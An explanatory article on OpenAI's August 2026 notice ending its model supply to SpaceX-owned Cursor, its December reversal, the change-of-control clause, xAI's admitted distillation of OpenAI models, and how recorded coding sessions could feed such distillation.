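# OpenAI's August 2026 decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and its reversal in December

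## What is Cursor, and how did SpaceX come to own it?

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave notice that it would stop supplying its AI models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier, and OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, but the cutoff never took place. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool.

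SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build on 30 November, according to *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build* (李, 2026). Until then, Grok Build was the name of a separate SpaceX coding program that runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. That program is now a companion to the larger product, which kept Cursor's editor and its choice of other companies' models unchanged.

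### From the editor to the model

In 2022, Michael Truell and three co-founders started Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, and they released the product the following year. Cursor is a code editor, a program for reading and writing source code, with AI built in from the start. Early versions mostly guessed the next few lines as the developer typed, as Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had done since 2021. Later versions take on whole tasks, and Cursor's announcement of the sale described them as "AI teammates" to whom a user can hand real work. More than a million people used the editor every day in April 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst note on the deal. *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used it.

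Cursor uses language models from Anysphere and from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose a developer wants Cursor to fix a broken login page. The developer first chooses a model from the model picker, a menu of the various companies' models. Cursor then assembles a message containing the request, the parts of the project's code that look relevant, some standing instructions, and a list of tools the model may use, such as searching the files or running the tests. Cursor sends this message through an API, a paid connection through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. The model returns either new code or a request to use one of the tools. If it requests a tool, Cursor runs it and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the page works or the model stops without fixing it. One instruction can take dozens of these rounds.

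Engineers call the software that surrounds a model in this way a harness. Cursor is one, and so is Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. A good harness can get noticeably better work out of the same model, and that improvement is a large part of what Cursor sells. Because Cursor is a harness, the customer's code and instructions pass through it on the way to the model, as do the model's answers on the way back.

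A customer normally pays Cursor, which pays the model's maker according to how much text the model reads and writes. A developer can also enter their own API key, an access code from the model's maker, and pay that company directly.

Cursor's sales grew very fast. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) rose from $1 million to $100 million in about twelve months, by the end of 2024, and reached $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. PitchBook used a figure of $2 billion in April 2026, and Lazarus used $4 billion in June. But Asplund estimated Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20%, so the company spent roughly $1.20 on delivering the service for every dollar its customers paid. For a business of this kind, much of that cost is the use of models. Cursor was in no immediate danger, because it had $2.7 billion in cash against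 about $550 million in liabilities (Fortune, 2026). But at that margin, more sales would have meant larger losses unless the models became cheaper.

### Customer and competitor

Cursor's suppliers had meanwhile become its rivals. Anthropic, whose Claude models Cursor offered, launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex. These tools work from the terminal and carry out whole tasks, so developers have less need for an editor. By Asplund's figures, Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion in February 2026, while Codex reached $1 billion in January. Lazarus recalled that three months before the sale, people in Silicon Valley were already saying Cursor was finished. Judging by revenue, that was premature, but the threat was serious enough that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its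 own model its top priority.

Cursor has difficulty competing on price with Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI pay only to run their models when someone uses those products, while Cursor pays whatever the model's maker charges for each request. But OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money whenever a Cursor user picks one of their models, so each had a reason to keep Cursor as a customer as well as a reason to win its users away.

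Anysphere responded by building Composer, its own line of coding models, which users can pick alongside models from outside companies. Anysphere avoids paying a competitor whenever a user gives Composer a task. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cited accounts of an upcoming Composer 3 that Cursor had trained from scratch, without the open Chinese model Kimi as a base, and with 10 to 20 times the computing power of the first Composer. Training at that scale takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and Cursor did not own them.

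### OpenAI's ties with Cursor

OpenAI's connection with Cursor is almost as old as Anysphere. OpenAI wrote in its August notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that the two had worked together for nearly four years, or since about the end of 2022, before Cursor was on the market. It supplied its models under a custom contract, as it typically does with large partners. The contract included a change-of-control clause, which lets one side cancel when someone buys the other.

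eWeek lists the OpenAI Startup Fund, OpenAI's venture fund for young AI companies, among the investors that put a reported $3.38 billion into Anysphere. It is unclear whether the fund still held shares in the summer of 2026. If it did, it would have received SpaceX stock for them. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had also looked into buying Cursor early in 2025, but no deal followed.

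### From an option to a purchase

Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in 2023. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX then absorbed xAI, effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that preceded the company's stock market flotation, reports that the AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The segment spent a further $12.7 billion on capital equipment. It had enormous computing power in its Colossus data centres but lacked companies that paid for Grok. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) mentions limited business adoption and a series of job cuts and restructurings.

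Each company therefore had what the other was short of. The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* reported that in mid-April 2026 xAI began renting Cursor tens of thousands of its chips to train a new model. A week later, on 21 April, SpaceX announced on X that it had the right either to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. PitchBook's analysts complained that the 72-word post left open whether the agreement was binding.

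It also left the purpose of the $10 billion unclear. SpaceX's filing of 1 June shows that it was closer to a penalty, though Nusca had taken it for the price of a collaboration that might lead to a purchase. Cursor and SpaceX had signed two contracts in April. In the first, SpaceX promised computing capacity, and the two companies agreed to improve existing models, including Grok, and perhaps to develop new ones. The second gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor. If SpaceX gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement because of a material breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe Cursor a termination fee of $1.5 billion and another $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Giving up the option would have cost SpaceX a sixth of the purchase price, which is why Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, considered the purchase highly likely.

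Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, and at the time of the option deal it was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. SpaceX's price was only a fifth higher, but the deal also gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips. That access probably appealed to Cursor because it lost money on every sale and relied on models it bought from competitors. Cursor told its customers that it would have access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world and could build stronger models that cost less to run. It pointed to Grok 4.6, which had just come out, as an early result of the joint work. IDC (2026), a market research firm, called GPU capacity the main constraint on developing the most advanced models.

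In its June filing, SpaceX said it wanted to offer its models to developers inside software they already used all day. It also wanted data. People who program with AI leave a record of what they asked for, how they revised the result and how they structured their software, and SpaceX told investors it expected this record to improve the training of its models, including Grok. A company is legally answerable for such statements in a registration document, so they are better evidence of its motives than a post on X. But the statements also helped sell shares, and Fortune noted how much the prospective purchase contributed to SpaceX's pitch to the stock market about its place in AI.

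Outside analysts were less sure that the price made sense. PitchBook subtitled its April note "$60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis" and calculated that SpaceX would pay 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue. Using June's revenue figure of $4 billion, the multiple falls to 15, which is still high for a business with a negative gross margin. Franco Granda, who covers SpaceX at PitchBook, suggested to Lazarus that SpaceX might also have wanted to keep Cursor from rivals, which it could do cheaply by paying in highly valued stock. This motive doesn't depend on Cursor's models ever being first-rate. It is plausible given OpenAI's reported interest in Cursor the year before, though neither SpaceX nor Cursor has described the deal that way.

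SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135, and on 16 June the company exercised its option to buy Cursor. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, described the aim as a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. SpaceX paid entirely in stock. The contract fixed the payment's value at $60 billion, but the number of shares depended on the average closing price over the seven trading days before completion, so a lower price meant issuing more shares. At the mid-June price of $192.46, SpaceX would have issued about 312 million shares. It issued about 389 million, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. If those shares made up the full $60 billion, the average price had dropped to about $154, and SpaceX's existing shareholders bore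 the difference through greater dilution of their holdings.

The purchase closed on Friday 14 August 2026, and Cursor became wholly owned by SpaceX. Granda told Lazarus that Musk controls nearly all of SpaceX's votes. The change of ownership also started a limited period in which OpenAI had the right to cancel the supply contract.

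## What did OpenAI announce on 28 August 2026?

Two weeks into that period, on the night of Friday 28 August, OpenAI published a four-paragraph blog post about Cursor. It had notified SpaceX the same day that it intended to wind down the supply contract. Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already offered until the proposed shutoff on 12 November, but it would get no new ones.

### The wording of the notice

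The blog post doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had sent SpaceX a formal notice of cancellation or had only declared an intention to end the contract and offered a date for discussion. A formal notice normally names a date and takes effect then, whether or not the other side agrees. OpenAI called the post "Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX" and described the decision as incredibly tough, so it plainly meant to end the contract. But it wrote only that it intended to do so, and it proposed a shutoff date rather than setting one.

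The refusal to supply future models could have affected Cursor well before 12 November. OpenAI's website then listed GPT-5.6 as its latest model. The next was Astra, a more powerful model that OpenAI said it had a new responsibility to keep within its terms. Once Astra came out, Cursor would have been selling an older generation of OpenAI's models while the contract was still running. OpenAI did not define a future model, so it was unclear whether Cursor would receive even a minor update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's help page for Cursor users suggests it would not, because OpenAI promised only the models that Cursor "uses today".

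OpenAI explained its distrust of SpaceX by citing two earlier episodes, one involving Twitter and the other xAI, which are both now part of SpaceX. Its first complaint was that Twitter broke its contract after Musk had bought the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) misreads this complaint, saying that SpaceX bought Twitter and that the purchase itself was the breach.

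OpenAI praised Cursor's team and product and did not accuse the company of breaching its contract. A supplier that wants to end a contract early often has to show that the customer breached it, but the sale to SpaceX had given OpenAI another way to end this one.

### The change-of-control clause

When one company buys another, the purchased company's contracts usually stay in force. Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet*, citing SpaceX's filing with the American securities regulator, describes a merger in which Cursor's company would survive and a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would take part. So the company that had a contract with OpenAI kept the same rights and duties under a new owner. If the contract had contained nothing about ownership, OpenAI would probably have had to keep supplying a competitor's subsidiary until the contract expired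 or Cursor broke it.

The change-of-control clause deals with this problem. Such a clause typically defines a change of control as a merger or the transfer of more than half of a company's voting shares. It lets a party cancel without proving that anyone did anything wrong. The contract does not end automatically, so if OpenAI had been content with SpaceX as the new owner, it could have let the contract continue.

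Most developers who use OpenAI's models accept its standard terms online. OpenAI said that custom contracts like Cursor's help ensure that a large partner complies with those terms and that the integration is safe at scale. It disclosed nothing about the clause except that the company had "a limited time window" to cancel.

Time limits like this protect the customer. Once the limit passed, Cursor and SpaceX would know that OpenAI could no longer cancel because of the new owner. Without a limit, OpenAI could have left Cursor uncertain for years and brought up the clause whenever the two disagreed about prices.

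The limit also forced OpenAI to judge SpaceX before seeing much of how it behaved as Cursor's owner. If OpenAI had let the deadline pass and SpaceX had later misused the models, OpenAI could still have acted, but it would probably have had to prove a breach first. By 28 August SpaceX had owned Cursor for only two weeks, which helps to explain why the post relied on the past conduct of Musk's other companies and cited nothing from those two weeks.

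It also means that sending a notice was the cautious choice even for a company that hoped to stay, since the company would otherwise lose the right when it lapsed, and the two sides could still agree to withdraw the notice. But OpenAI did not present its notice as a step in a negotiation, and the clause alone isn't enough to tell whether it was one.

OpenAI had known about the sale for much longer than two weeks. SpaceX had exercised its option 73 days before the notice. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement by Cursor's lawyers, gave the third quarter as the expected time of closing. But the purchase still had to meet conditions, and OpenAI gained the right to cancel only once control had changed. The clause, as OpenAI described it, would not have stopped it from telling developers in June what it was considering, which would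 have given them more time to prepare than the formal notice did.

### The timetable

OpenAI gave notice on 28 August, 14 days after the purchase closed on 14 August. The proposed shutoff date, 12 November, was 76 days after the notice and 90 days after the closing.

The Next Web counted 75 days of notice because it dated the announcement to Saturday 29 August. OpenAI's post is dated Friday 28 August, but it was probably already Saturday in Europe when the post appeared.

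Ninety days is a more common deadline in contracts than 76. The most likely explanation is that the clause required any cancellation to take effect within 90 days of the change of control. This is an inference, since the contract is unpublished, but OpenAI's wording supports it. OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided, whereas contracts usually set a minimum so that the other side has time to prepare. A maximum makes sense if the right to cancel expires on a particular day. OpenAI also wrote that it would delay the cancellation to "the latest date we can", which also suggests a deadline.

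The 12 November date could also have come from a 75-day notice period in the contract, if a notice sent on Friday counted from Saturday. The 90 days would then be a coincidence. This reading is less natural, because OpenAI described a window that opened with the change of control, but the dates alone do not rule it out.

If the 90-day reading is right, OpenAI's claim to have given the maximum notice was true at the time, but it made the company look slightly more generous than it was. OpenAI could have given developers up to 90 days, but 14 of those days had passed before it announced anything.

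Constantin reported that OpenAI extended the deadline in November. If the same reading is correct and OpenAI's right to cancel expired on 12 November, it probably needed SpaceX or Cursor to agree to the extension, because one company usually cannot change a date in a contract alone.

### What would have ended

The notice concerned only the models OpenAI supplied through Cursor. According to IDC, Cursor was expected to lose OpenAI's models from its model picker and its contractual access to future OpenAI models.

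Developers could have kept using OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, because the notice did not affect their separate API agreements with OpenAI. Codex also remained available, on its own and as an extension inside Cursor. OpenAI's help page explained how to set up both options, though neither replaced everything that Cursor did with OpenAI's models.

The August plan would have ended the most convenient way to use OpenAI's models in Cursor, but people could still have used them there in other ways.

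### What was still open

The help page is also the best evidence of how much remained unsettled. OpenAI wrote there that it was "planning to" wind down the contract and would continue to provide its current models during the transition, until November. Cursor could choose to end access sooner, so OpenAI could not guarantee that developers would have the models in Cursor until then.

The 12 November date was not final. OpenAI said it would share the official termination date once the two companies had confirmed it. This is a little odd, since OpenAI could presumably use its right to terminate without anyone's consent. Perhaps it wanted an orderly handover, which would have required Cursor's cooperation, or perhaps it expected to discuss more than the date. Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, reported for Reuters that Michael Truell, the Cursor co-founder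 who had become a SpaceX executive, said on X that the company was speaking with OpenAI's team to resolve the issue.

Shah and Kalia wrote that OpenAI "plans to stop" providing models and described the date as a proposal. Much of the other early coverage was less careful. The technology news site The Information used the present tense in its headline, *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*, and anyone who read only the headline could have concluded that access had ended on Friday night. The summary underneath was more accurate, stating that the contract would be terminated in the future. The Next Web and IDC did not describe an immediate cutoff, but both treated 12 November as a settled date.

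On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed a date for doing so. It revoked no access that day, and Cursor's users could still choose the same OpenAI models the next morning. Constantin later wrote that the notice "was never an overnight blackout". Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), published after the new agreement in December, went back to describing the notice as an intention with a proposed date.

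## Had Musk's companies broken OpenAI's terms?

xAI very probably had, on the evidence of Musk's own testimony. Twitter is a harder case. It did cut off OpenAI's access to its data, but whether that broke a contract depends on the wording of a licence that isn't public. OpenAI's terms of service also had nothing to do with the Twitter dispute, because there OpenAI was the customer.

### Twitter's data licence

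When Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, OpenAI had access to Twitter's data for training its models. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 27 April 2023 that OpenAI paid about $2 million a year for a licence and used the data to help build ChatGPT. Musk thought the payment was too little and cut OpenAI off. OpenAI linked to the Times report in its August notice, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls* summarises it.

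Musk had announced the cutoff himself in early December 2022, about five weeks after taking over Twitter and days after ChatGPT came out. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2022), he wrote that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's data and had "put that on pause for now". He wanted to understand more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans. He did not mention price, though he may well have asked about revenue plans because he was thinking about what OpenAI should pay. Neither explanation amounts to an accusation that OpenAI had misused the data or failed to pay for it.

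Unless OpenAI had breached the licence, Twitter needed a term in it that allowed Twitter to stop supplying the data. Musk had only just heard of the arrangement when he ordered the pause, which was already in force when he tweeted about it. The pause was probably a breach if the licence ran for a fixed term or required notice, but not if it let Twitter suspend access at any time, as some data licences do.

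OpenAI wrote that Twitter "broke" the terms of the contract, "alongside many others", but did not identify the term or cite a court ruling. The "many others" are probably the landlords and suppliers that sued Twitter over unpaid bills after the takeover.

The pause may not have hurt OpenAI much. A month later, Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a closed body of text and was rumoured to be training GPT-4 already, so new tweets might have made little difference. But OpenAI cited the episode to show how Musk treats contracts, and the abruptness of the pause matters more for that than how much OpenAI lost.

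The comparison is a little awkward for OpenAI. Twitter stopped supplying OpenAI in 2022 because Twitter's new owner disliked a deal he had inherited, and OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor in 2026 because it distrusted Cursor's new owner. OpenAI can reply that it had an express right to cancel and gave notice, while Musk's tweet doesn't mention any notice.

### Musk's testimony about xAI

Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had given about $38 million to support. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026. On 30 April, the third day of Musk's testimony, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him about xAI during cross-examination.

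Savitt's questions were about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial* quotes a CNBC report in which Musk said it was "partly" true that xAI had used some of OpenAI's models to train its own. Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

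"Partly" could mean that OpenAI's outputs made up a small share of Grok's training data, or that xAI used them for only some versions of Grok. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) paraphrased the answer as "to some extent". None of these three accounts includes the amount of material xAI used or a date, and Musk's answer would fit either an occasional experiment or a large, systematic effort.

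His word "validate" also makes the practice seem milder. Developers validate a model by checking its answers, for example by having a stronger model mark them, and the weaker model need not learn anything from this. If xAI had done only this, OpenAI would have had less to complain about. But Musk gave this explanation after agreeing that xAI had trained its models partly with OpenAI's, so the admission still stands. Developers also often train on the answers that the stronger model approves, so validation can be part of training.

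According to CNBC, Musk also suggested that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build the company. He may have meant only that xAI's employees wrote code with ChatGPT, as people at many software companies do.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, as Particle News noted in its summary of the testimony. A company can put an answer from ChatGPT into a report or a product, but it can't use that answer to develop a rival such as Grok. Even validation might break the rule if it helped xAI build Grok, depending on the exact wording of the terms.

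Musk's answer shows a breach only if someone at xAI also accepted OpenAI's terms and OpenAI did not give xAI special permission. Both are very likely. OpenAI makes its terms a condition of using its models, and it is hard to imagine it letting a competitor founded by Musk train on them.

OpenAI slightly overstated the testimony when it wrote that Musk had "admitted" under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. In the answers that Reuters and CNBC reported, he admitted what xAI had done and defended it as normal. OpenAI itself concluded that this violated the terms. That conclusion is reasonable, but the trial did not test it, because the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, not xAI's training methods.

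A breach of terms is not necessarily illegal in any other way. The usual remedies are to close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract. Particle News described the legality of distillation as unsettled. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* considers distillation under trade secret law, which raises different questions. In its notice, OpenAI accused xAI only of violating the terms.

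### The defence that everyone does it

Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Faces OpenAI Snub as ChatGPT Maker Cuts Ties* (2026), published within hours of OpenAI's notice, that SpaceX had not immediately responded to its request for comment. Truell's reply on X was about talks to resolve the dispute. But Musk had already answered the charge against xAI in April, when he called the practice standard.

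This description of the industry is at least partly right. Semafor also called distillation common, but said it was becoming less accepted. In February 2026, two months before Musk testified, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of violating its terms by distilling its models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In April the White House's science and technology office accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Beck Reed Riden observed that Musk's testimony complicated this story, since an American company had now admitted to distilling another American company's models.

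Distillation by other customers does not make xAI's conduct permissible under OpenAI's terms, which clearly forbid it. xAI's defence would be stronger if the rule were vague, or if OpenAI had knowingly tolerated distillation for years. But Particle News noted that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, have tried to block distillation and have named Chinese firms they suspect of it.

The Chinese cases show how serious such a breach can become, but xAI's may have been much smaller. Musk's reported answers include nothing about fraudulent accounts or millions of exchanges with OpenAI's models.

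OpenAI also said that its terms are "similar to xAI's own", though it did not quote either set. If both companies impose the same restriction, xAI can hardly argue that it is unreasonable, but this does not make it any more certain that Musk's companies broke OpenAI's terms.

Musk himself had objected when he thought another company was training on his data. In April 2023, after Microsoft dropped Twitter from its advertising platform, he wrote: "They trained illegally using Twitter data. Lawsuit time." In *‘Lawsuit time’*, Meyer (2023) described the outburst as part of a long-running conflict, partly caused by Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI. The cases differ in that tweets are mostly written by people, whereas Grok's borrowed material came from a model. Still, it is difficult to see why training on Twitter's data without permission should be illegal while training on OpenAI's outputs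 against its terms is standard practice.

Semafor guessed that Musk might feel entitled to distil ChatGPT because he helped found OpenAI and believes that others stole it from him. That might explain why he was so unembarrassed about it in court, but feeling entitled would not have given xAI the right to do it.

### From Twitter and xAI to Cursor

Some coverage conflated the two episodes. The Week (2026) wrote that SpaceX had broken a contract with OpenAI and cited Musk's admission about xAI as the example. But the Twitter episode concerned a contract under which OpenAI bought data, and most of the conduct by Musk's companies that OpenAI complained about took place before xAI became part of SpaceX. Twitter's pause came more than three years before SpaceX absorbed xAI and X. OpenAI cited no breach by SpaceX's rocket or satellite business. Musk's control of the companies connects the episodes.

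The Twitter episode is weak evidence that SpaceX would misuse OpenAI's models. It suggests that Musk may drop an agreement he finds unfavourable, which is a good reason to be careful about relying on him as a supplier. But OpenAI was the supplier to Cursor, so if SpaceX had dropped that contract, OpenAI would have lost a customer and its models would have been no less safe.

xAI's conduct is much more relevant. It involved OpenAI's models, and the company responsible was now part of the same group as Cursor and still made a competing model. The weakness is that it tells us about xAI's staff and not Cursor's. OpenAI accused Cursor of no misuse, although Cursor had also been developing coding models of its own.

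xAI's record is probably a better guide than Cursor's to how the outputs would be used after the sale, even though it comes from one admission, of conduct whose scale is uncertain. Cursor's record was good, and OpenAI had little reason to expect a change if Truell and his colleagues still decided what happened to the outputs. But SpaceX could replace Cursor's managers or its policies, and it wanted Cursor's data to improve Grok.

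OpenAI could instead have tried to write stricter rules into a new custom contract with SpaceX. xAI's distillation probably took place under OpenAI's standard terms, so it does not show that a contract with closer supervision would have failed, though it gives OpenAI a reason to want more than a promise to follow the rules.

A report about Anthropic's models would have supported OpenAI's case better than the Twitter episode, but OpenAI did not mention it in the notice. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cites a report by The Information that xAI spent months training a coding model directly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic revoked xAI's official access to Claude in January 2026, but xAI's engineers reportedly kept using it by other routes.

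If the account is right, xAI distilled the models of two competitors and continued after one of them objected. The account also concerns coding, the work people do in Cursor. This would make OpenAI's distrust considerably easier to defend, but it would also make a cutoff look less effective, since Anthropic's cutoff had not stopped xAI from using Claude.

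## How could supplying Cursor have helped a rival, and why did Astra matter?

Every answer from an OpenAI model passed through Cursor on its way to the user, so after 14 August SpaceX could in principle have kept those answers and used them to train Grok, the model made by its AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceX probably had more to gain from Astra's answers than from those of the OpenAI models Cursor already offered, because Grok roughly matched the existing models at coding in SpaceXAI's own published tests. Astra was also the first OpenAI model that might be able to break into well-defended computer systems unaided, and OpenAI would have had less control over how people used it inside another company's product.

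### How distillation works

Suppose SpaceXAI wanted Grok to fix bugs as well as a stronger model does. It would first collect many requests together with the stronger model's answers, then throw out the bad answers. When the answers are code, a computer can do most of this sorting by applying each answer to a copy of the project, running the project's tests, and keeping the answer only if they pass. Finally, SpaceXAI would train Grok to give the remaining answers to the same requests.

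Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens the stronger model chose become more probable. The usual objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

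*D* is the filtered collection, *x* is a request and *y* is the stronger model's answer to it. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model in training, with parameters *θ*, assigns to the answer's next token, given the request and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the total, but only about 0.51 once training has raised its probability to 0.6. After many such adjustments, the model in training tends to write what the stronger one would have written, often even for requests outside the collection. SpaceXAI would need only the text of the answers for this, not the stronger model's parameters.

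Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as legitimate but objects to using it on a competitor's model without permission.

A competitor can also benefit from a strong model without copying its answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Those grades could then guide reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Some distillers want a strong model mainly to invent tasks for this kind of training. Cursor needs this less because its users give it real tasks all day.

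### Why recorded coding sessions are valuable

Public code is mostly finished work, with little trace of how the programmer got there. The record of a Cursor session can include the files the model opened, the commands it ran, the error messages that came back, what it tried next and whether the developer kept the result. A model meant to work alone for an hour has to learn this sequence. An AI company training on such a session would normally count only the stronger model's tokens in the formula and treat the error messages and file contents as part of the request. Grok would then learn how to react to a failed test, which is more useful than learning to predict the wording of the failure.

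The sessions are also fairly easy to filter. If the tests passed at the end and the developer kept the change, the answer was probably good, and nobody has to be paid to check it.

The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused in February seem to have valued the same material. All three campaigns targeted coding, tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks. MiniMax, which ran the largest campaign, focused almost entirely on these. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that distillers much prefer the newest model to the one before.

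IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) applied this reasoning to Cursor. IDC thought Cursor could produce a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI outputs from debugging, code review and other complex work, and that these outputs would be particularly valuable if they included Astra's.

SpaceXAI's test results support that emphasis. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 a score of 51.2% on APEX-SWE, a set of realistic software tasks, against 39.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra was to succeed. The two tied at 84% on a test of questions about existing code. SpaceXAI chose which tests to publish, and models with similar scores can be good at different things, so copying GPT-5.6 might still have improved Grok. But copying a model of about the same strength usually brings limited gains.

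### How many answers could Cursor have collected?

Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). If Cursor handled 10 million requests a day, it would have received about 500,000 OpenAI answers a day, and 38 million in the 76 days between the notice and the proposed shutoff. The 10 million is an assumption for illustration, equal to about ten requests for each of the roughly one million people who used the editor daily in April.

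For comparison, Anthropic has published counts for each of the three campaigns it reported in February, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of running a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used more than 25,000 accounts.

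| Campaign | Exchanges with Claude | Days Cursor would need at the assumed rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | less than 1 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 7 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 26 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 |

If the assumption is roughly right, Cursor's ordinary business would have produced as many answers as the largest distillation campaign Anthropic knew of, without any false accounts. If Cursor handled only a million requests a day, the total would be 3.8 million, still slightly more than Moonshot's.

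The comparison overstates the training value of Cursor's stream in some ways. A distiller writes its prompts to draw out a particular skill, while Cursor's users ask for whatever they need, including many trivial edits. One task can also take dozens of requests. At 20 requests per task, the 38 million answers would come from 1.9 million tasks. Under its own rules, Cursor also can't train on many of its users' sessions.

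### What Cursor's policies allowed

Those rules depended on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on a customer's data while the setting is on. If the customer turns it off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editing actions and use them to train its models. The setting is on by default for everyone in a team account, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quoted the company as saying that more than half of all users had it on. In the example, that would cut the 38 million answers to 19 million or fewer, assuming users with the setting on send at least as many requests as the average user.

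Cursor makes a similar promise in its terms of service. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, has a version dated 3 September 2026 in which Cursor commits not to train on content, or let any third party do so, unless the user has explicitly agreed. The clause covers both what the user types and what the model suggests.

These policies protect Cursor's customers but do little for OpenAI. Although a developer can agree to let Cursor train on a session, only OpenAI can waive its ban on using its outputs to build a competing model. OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor presumably dealt with this, since Cursor was already training Composer, but the contract is not public.

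The sale also greatly weakened Cursor's promise about third parties. In February 2026 Cursor still stated in its entry in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, that data from users without Privacy Mode was "never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was a third party then, but it became Cursor's sister company on 14 August.

### The joint training of Grok 4.5

By then Cursor and SpaceXAI had already trained a model together, Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026, about a month before SpaceX completed the purchase. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training used "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of developers working with AI agents. It is unclear how this fits with the February promise. Cursor may have regarded Grok 4.5 as its own model, or changed the policy in the meantime.

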